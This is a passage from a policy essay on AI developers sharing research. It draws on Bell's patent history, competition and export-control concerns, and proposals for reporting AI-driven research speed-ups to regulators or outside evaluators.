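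This punishment works only if the group can keep its discoveries from the cheat, which it can't do if members publish everything. A private group can exclude cheats, but it also excludes newcomers. Before 1956, for example, Bell exchanged patent rights with a few large electrical companies, while the small firms that later made most use of the patents had to negotiate for themselves.

Competition law limits groups of developers that agree to share their work. Regulators tend to look more favourably on rivals that share safety results with everyone than on market leaders that exchange valuable methods only with each other. An agreement to share could become a way to fix prices, slow development together or deny a new competitor what it needs. A developer might therefore want regulators' approval before joining a group, even if the group's main purpose was safety.

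The law can sometimes push a dominant company towards openness. A company may generally choose whom it deals with, but the case against Bell treated its refusal to license patents as one of several ways it had excluded competitors. That case took seven years to settle. An AI developer could release many generations of models in that time, so an order to share its old patents might come too late to matter.

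Security interests can lead a government to protect a dominant company. The US Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against breaking up Bell. The government settled without requiring Bell to sell Western Electric, which helps explain why free patents helped Bell's telephone rivals so little. If a government came to depend on one AI developer, it could have a similar reason to protect that developer's position.

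Governments may also restrict sharing because foreign rivals would benefit. After the White House issued an order on AI in October 2023, CSET warned that open-weight models could weaken American limits on chip exports to China, since adapting a trained model takes far less computing power than training one. But companies in several countries now publish weights, so if one country stopped its developers from sharing, those elsewhere could still release models of similar ability.

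### Disclosing progress without the methods

Under a narrower norm, developers would report how much AI is speeding up their research, but not how it does so. Outsiders know little about this. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI while warning of its dangers.

Anthropic already reports the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Rivals can learn very little about a company's methods from such a figure, but it's hard to interpret because companies can define "lead" differently and rate their own work. A common definition and an outside check would make the numbers more useful. Developers could also report how long they use a new model internally before releasing it, which would show how much of a head start their own researchers get.

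METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator can publish an estimate of the overall speed-up without revealing the methods behind it. Similar assessments of OpenAI and Google would show how their pace compares.

Vague figures protect secrets but can hide which developer is progressing faster. Suppose two developers normally gain 16 points a year on Epoch's index, and AI makes one 2 times as fast and the other 1.5 times as fast. The first then gains 32 points a year and the second 24, so the gap between them widens by 8 points a year. If both report only that their research is "between 1.5 and 2.5 times as fast", nobody can tell from the reports that the gap is widening.

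Publishing more exact figures could make a close race more dangerous by showing a follower that it needs to hurry. Developers could instead give the figures in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator, which would publish a warning only if the speed-up passed an agreed level. Governments would then have time to prepare, and rivals would learn less about each other. But the public would have to trust the body that held the figures, and that body would need to work quickly. METR's study took about 11 weeks, longer than the typical model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index.
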